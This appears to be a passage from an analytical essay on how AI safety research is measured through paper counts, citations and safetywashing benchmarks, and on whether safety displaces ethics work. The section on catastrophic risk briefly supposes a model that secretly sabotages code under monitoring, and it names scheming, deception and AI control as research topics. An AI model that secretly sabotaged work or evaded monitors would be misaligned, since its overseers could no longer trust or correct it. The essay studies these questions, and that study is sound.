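The linked fraction fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16 percent, in 2026. The 2019 figure is too small to mean much, but the totals imply that about a third of the papers from 2019 to 2025 had a link, roughly twice the 2026 fraction. Some of the fall may come from new organisations that the list doesn't yet include. Still, most of the recent growth seems to come from people outside the organisations that built the field. The tracker's makers conclude that people who want to help should try to improve the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work, instead of only increasing the number of papers and researchers.

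This result also bears on the complaint that a few wealthy donors bought AI safety its place in research, because direct grants from the listed funders can't explain most of the papers. Donors could still have had a large indirect influence, for example by paying for the early work that made the subject respectable, and acknowledgements wouldn't show that influence.

### The 2 percent figure as evidence of neglect

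ETO called its 2024 update *Still a drop in the bucket*, and news outlets had already reached the same conclusion from its first count. Semafor wrote that safety research "pales in comparison" to AI research as a whole, which raised questions about public and private priorities. Its reporter argued for more public money for basic AI research and academics' computing power, and thought this would probably achieve more than a comprehensive AI bill.

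DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reported ETO's figure as less than 2 percent, though ETO's totals give about 2.5 percent. It also presented the result as the research focus of "the industry", but ETO had counted articles from all sources, including universities and companies.

The count supports a modest version of the neglect claim, that safety was a small part of AI research from 2017 to 2022. ETO found that computer vision made up 32 percent of AI articles in those years, robotics 15 percent and language processing 11 percent. Safety had less than a quarter as many articles as language processing.

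The count doesn't show whether a 2 percent share is too small. Finke believes the safety share at AI companies should be very high, but says the right level is hard to determine. Semafor's reporter noted that 30,000 papers sounds like a lot for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety came before the Model T. People can draw opposite conclusions from the same figure, depending on how dangerous they think AI is and how much they think more research would help.

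The figure is even less useful for ranking concerns. ETO's definition groups fairness and explainability with alignment, so a paper on biased hiring software and a paper on deceptive models both add to the 2 percent. If fairness research doubled while alignment research stayed the same, ETO's share would rise, and a reader who cared only about catastrophe might be wrongly reassured. Someone who thinks present harms get too little attention can cite the 2 percent with as much justification as someone who worries about extinction.

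### Whether safety research displaces ethics research

Roytburg and Miller use the term "distraction argument" for the complaint that worry about future catastrophes draws resources away from present harms. Critics who make this argument say that justice for the marginalised people who suffer most of those harms is being made to wait until speculative risks have been dealt with. Silva and Oduro similarly write that AI safety has become the dominant way of assessing AI and is overshadowing AI ethics.

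In Silva and Oduro's data, the safety and ethics shares both rose between 2020 and 2025, while the rest of the corpus, which is general machine learning and reliability research, fell from about 95 to 88 percent. Safety therefore gained share from that research rather than from ethics.

Silva and Oduro report that the ethics share at mainstream venues, where the two fields compete most directly, "fell to 4.2%" in 2025. That is lower than in some earlier year, but about the same as the average for 2020 to 2024, which was about 4.1 percent by their totals. The fall is therefore little evidence that safety papers are displacing ethics papers.

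This is evidence against a strong form of the distraction argument, in which ethics research shrinks, but it doesn't rule out a weaker form. Public concern about AI grew a great deal after 2022, and ethics research might have grown much faster than the conferences did if it hadn't been competing with safety. A count of papers can't show what would have happened otherwise. The argument is also about money and political attention, which can shift without immediately affecting publication. A cut in ethics funding in 2024, for instance, might not reduce the number of published papers until 2026 or later.

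Evidence about individual researchers would be more useful. If safety is displacing ethics, some researchers who used to publish on ethics should have moved to safety, and fewer new ones should be entering ethics. Roytburg and Miller's author records could help test this, but their single score per author can't show who moved or in which direction.

Signs of a shift are clearer inside companies. Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while attention to bias declined. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of academic ones dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. On misinformation, they counted 53 academic papers and eight from companies, after adjusting for authorship.

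They blame commercial incentives as well as the belief in existential risk. A company that sells a chatbot may prefer not to publish a study of the chatbot's biases, whatever its staff believe about extinction. The commercial explanation seems at least as plausible as the one based on belief, because much of the alignment research that companies publish also improves their products. If the commercial explanation is right, ethics research at companies could have declined even if nobody there worried about catastrophe.

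### Catastrophic risk in published work

Silva and Oduro's own results weaken the usual form of the distraction argument. Only 28 of their safety papers were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biorisk, compared with 4,226 papers on ethics. So few papers can't have taken much space from ethics at these conferences. If safety has displaced ethics there, the cause must be the much larger body of work on interpreting, training and attacking models.

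The figure of 28 appeals to people with quite different views. Silva and Oduro use it to argue that safety researchers rarely study the dangers they publicly cite to justify their field. Someone who fears those dangers could use it to argue that the most important problems are the most neglected. Both arguments hold only if the four topics cover most of the relevant research.

The 28 papers probably don't include all the relevant work, because the classifier assigns each paper only one main topic. A hypothetical paper testing whether a monitoring system can catch a model that secretly sabotages code would be about monitoring, control and scheming, but it would not be counted among the 28 if the classifier chose monitoring.

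The next table shows how quickly the total grows with a wider choice of topics, using Silva and Oduro's counts.

| Topics included | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, biorisk | 28 | 1.3% |
| The same, plus model organisms, monitoring, scalable oversight and agent foundations | 199 | 9.1% |
| The same, plus interpretability | 960 | 44.0% |

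The share in the last row is surely too high, since much interpretability research has other aims, and the share in the first row is too low. The true share of safety papers that bear on catastrophe lies between them. Finding it would require asking authors about their aims, or at least reading past the abstract.

Some of the missing work also appears outside the ten conferences. Delaney and colleagues found nine papers from three companies in two and a half years on safety evaluations, which they define as tests for dangerous capabilities. Silva and Oduro found 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations at the ten conferences in six years. A few papers may be in both counts, but companies clearly do a large part of this work and often publish it elsewhere. Researchers who study biological weapons have another reason not to publish, because a detailed paper could help the people it is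 meant to stop.

On AI control, by contrast, Delaney and colleagues found no company papers up to July 2024, and the conference counts are tiny too. The subject was new then, and these counts may have ended a year or two too early to include much work on it, but several methods of counting all show that very little had been published by then.

### Papers as a measure of effort

A paper may take one student a few months or a large team more than a year. Training a big model for an experiment can cost far more than writing a proof, but each paper counts as one. Finke considers this the biggest fault of the company study and suggests weighting papers by the number of authors or some other estimate of effort.

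Strauss and colleagues used a related correction called fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half a paper and half its citations. This prevents large collaborations from counting in full for every institution involved, and it reduced their sample by about two fifths. The correction doesn't measure how much work a paper took, so a paper with 40 authors still counts as no more than one.

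A field's share of papers differs from its share of research effort only if its papers take more or less work, on average, than other papers. If the average safety paper took twice as much work as the average of other AI papers, a 3 percent share of papers would mean nearly 6 percent of the effort. An ethics paper based on a year of interviews may take more time but less computing power than a paper that runs existing models on existing tests, so it isn't obvious which field's effort a count of papers overstates.

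Citations also indicate how much attention papers receive. In ETO's data for 2017 to 2022, safety articles had about twice as many citations on average as AI articles overall, and they received about 5 percent of all citations to AI research. That share is still small, but safety looks less neglected by this measure than by its share of papers.

Treating that 5 percent as the better estimate would be a mistake, because a few papers can dominate an average. Strauss and colleagues give 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's generative AI research, but note that their data apparently lack the roughly 13,000 citations to one OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback. Including them would raise the company's citation total by almost three quarters without adding any research.

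Citations also reflect who wrote a paper and how useful it is. Company papers in the study averaged 78 citations and academic ones 22. After Strauss and colleagues adjusted for topic, company papers still had about 4.5 times the odds of being in the most-cited 1 percent. Many researchers cite chatbot training methods because they want to build chatbots. High citation counts for safety research may therefore show that some of it is commercially valuable, but that is weak evidence of how well the field is dealing with its main problems.

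### Capability gains counted as safety

If some safety papers mainly make models more capable, a count will overstate the effort that goes into safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looks for this problem in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to show progress. It defines safetywashing as presenting improvements in general capability as advances in safety.

They first gave each language model a capabilities score. To do this, they took its results on a range of tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined them into the single number that best captured the differences between models. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark:

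capabilities correlation = rank correlation between capabilities score and safety score

A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. Ren and colleagues treat values below 40 percent as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
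|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in scalable oversight research | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

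About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a larger model. Jailbreak tests and the bias benchmarks that Ren and colleagues chose for their main comparison had low correlations with general capability, so progress on those is more likely to be separate from general progress.

Alignment training and scalable oversight make up 511 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers, or 23 percent. Leaving out both topics would reduce safety's share of the corpus from 3.1 to 2.4 percent. It would remove a larger share of company research, because 39 percent of the papers in the IAPS study were on enhancing human feedback.

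Removing all these papers would go too far, though. Ren and colleagues compared different models, while researchers testing a training method often compare the same model with and without it, so the model's size can't explain the improvement. Some researchers also argue that scalable oversight will solve problems that current benchmarks don't capture. Delaney and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research, and that some work is both. Ren and colleagues also didn't test interpretability, the largest topic in both conference counts, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

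Their account of why safetywashing happens is more worrying for anyone who uses paper counts to follow a trend. Researchers may describe capability work as safety to win grants, and companies may do so to look responsible. Work by a well-known safety team may also count as safety because of who wrote it. If these habits spread, classifiers that read only abstracts would count more capability work as safety. Few conference papers acknowledge grants from specialist safety funders, so those grants are probably not the main cause there, but reputation and public pressure could have the same effect.

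Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability. Researchers who count papers could use those figures to separate out papers whose evidence is a score that any larger model would also improve.
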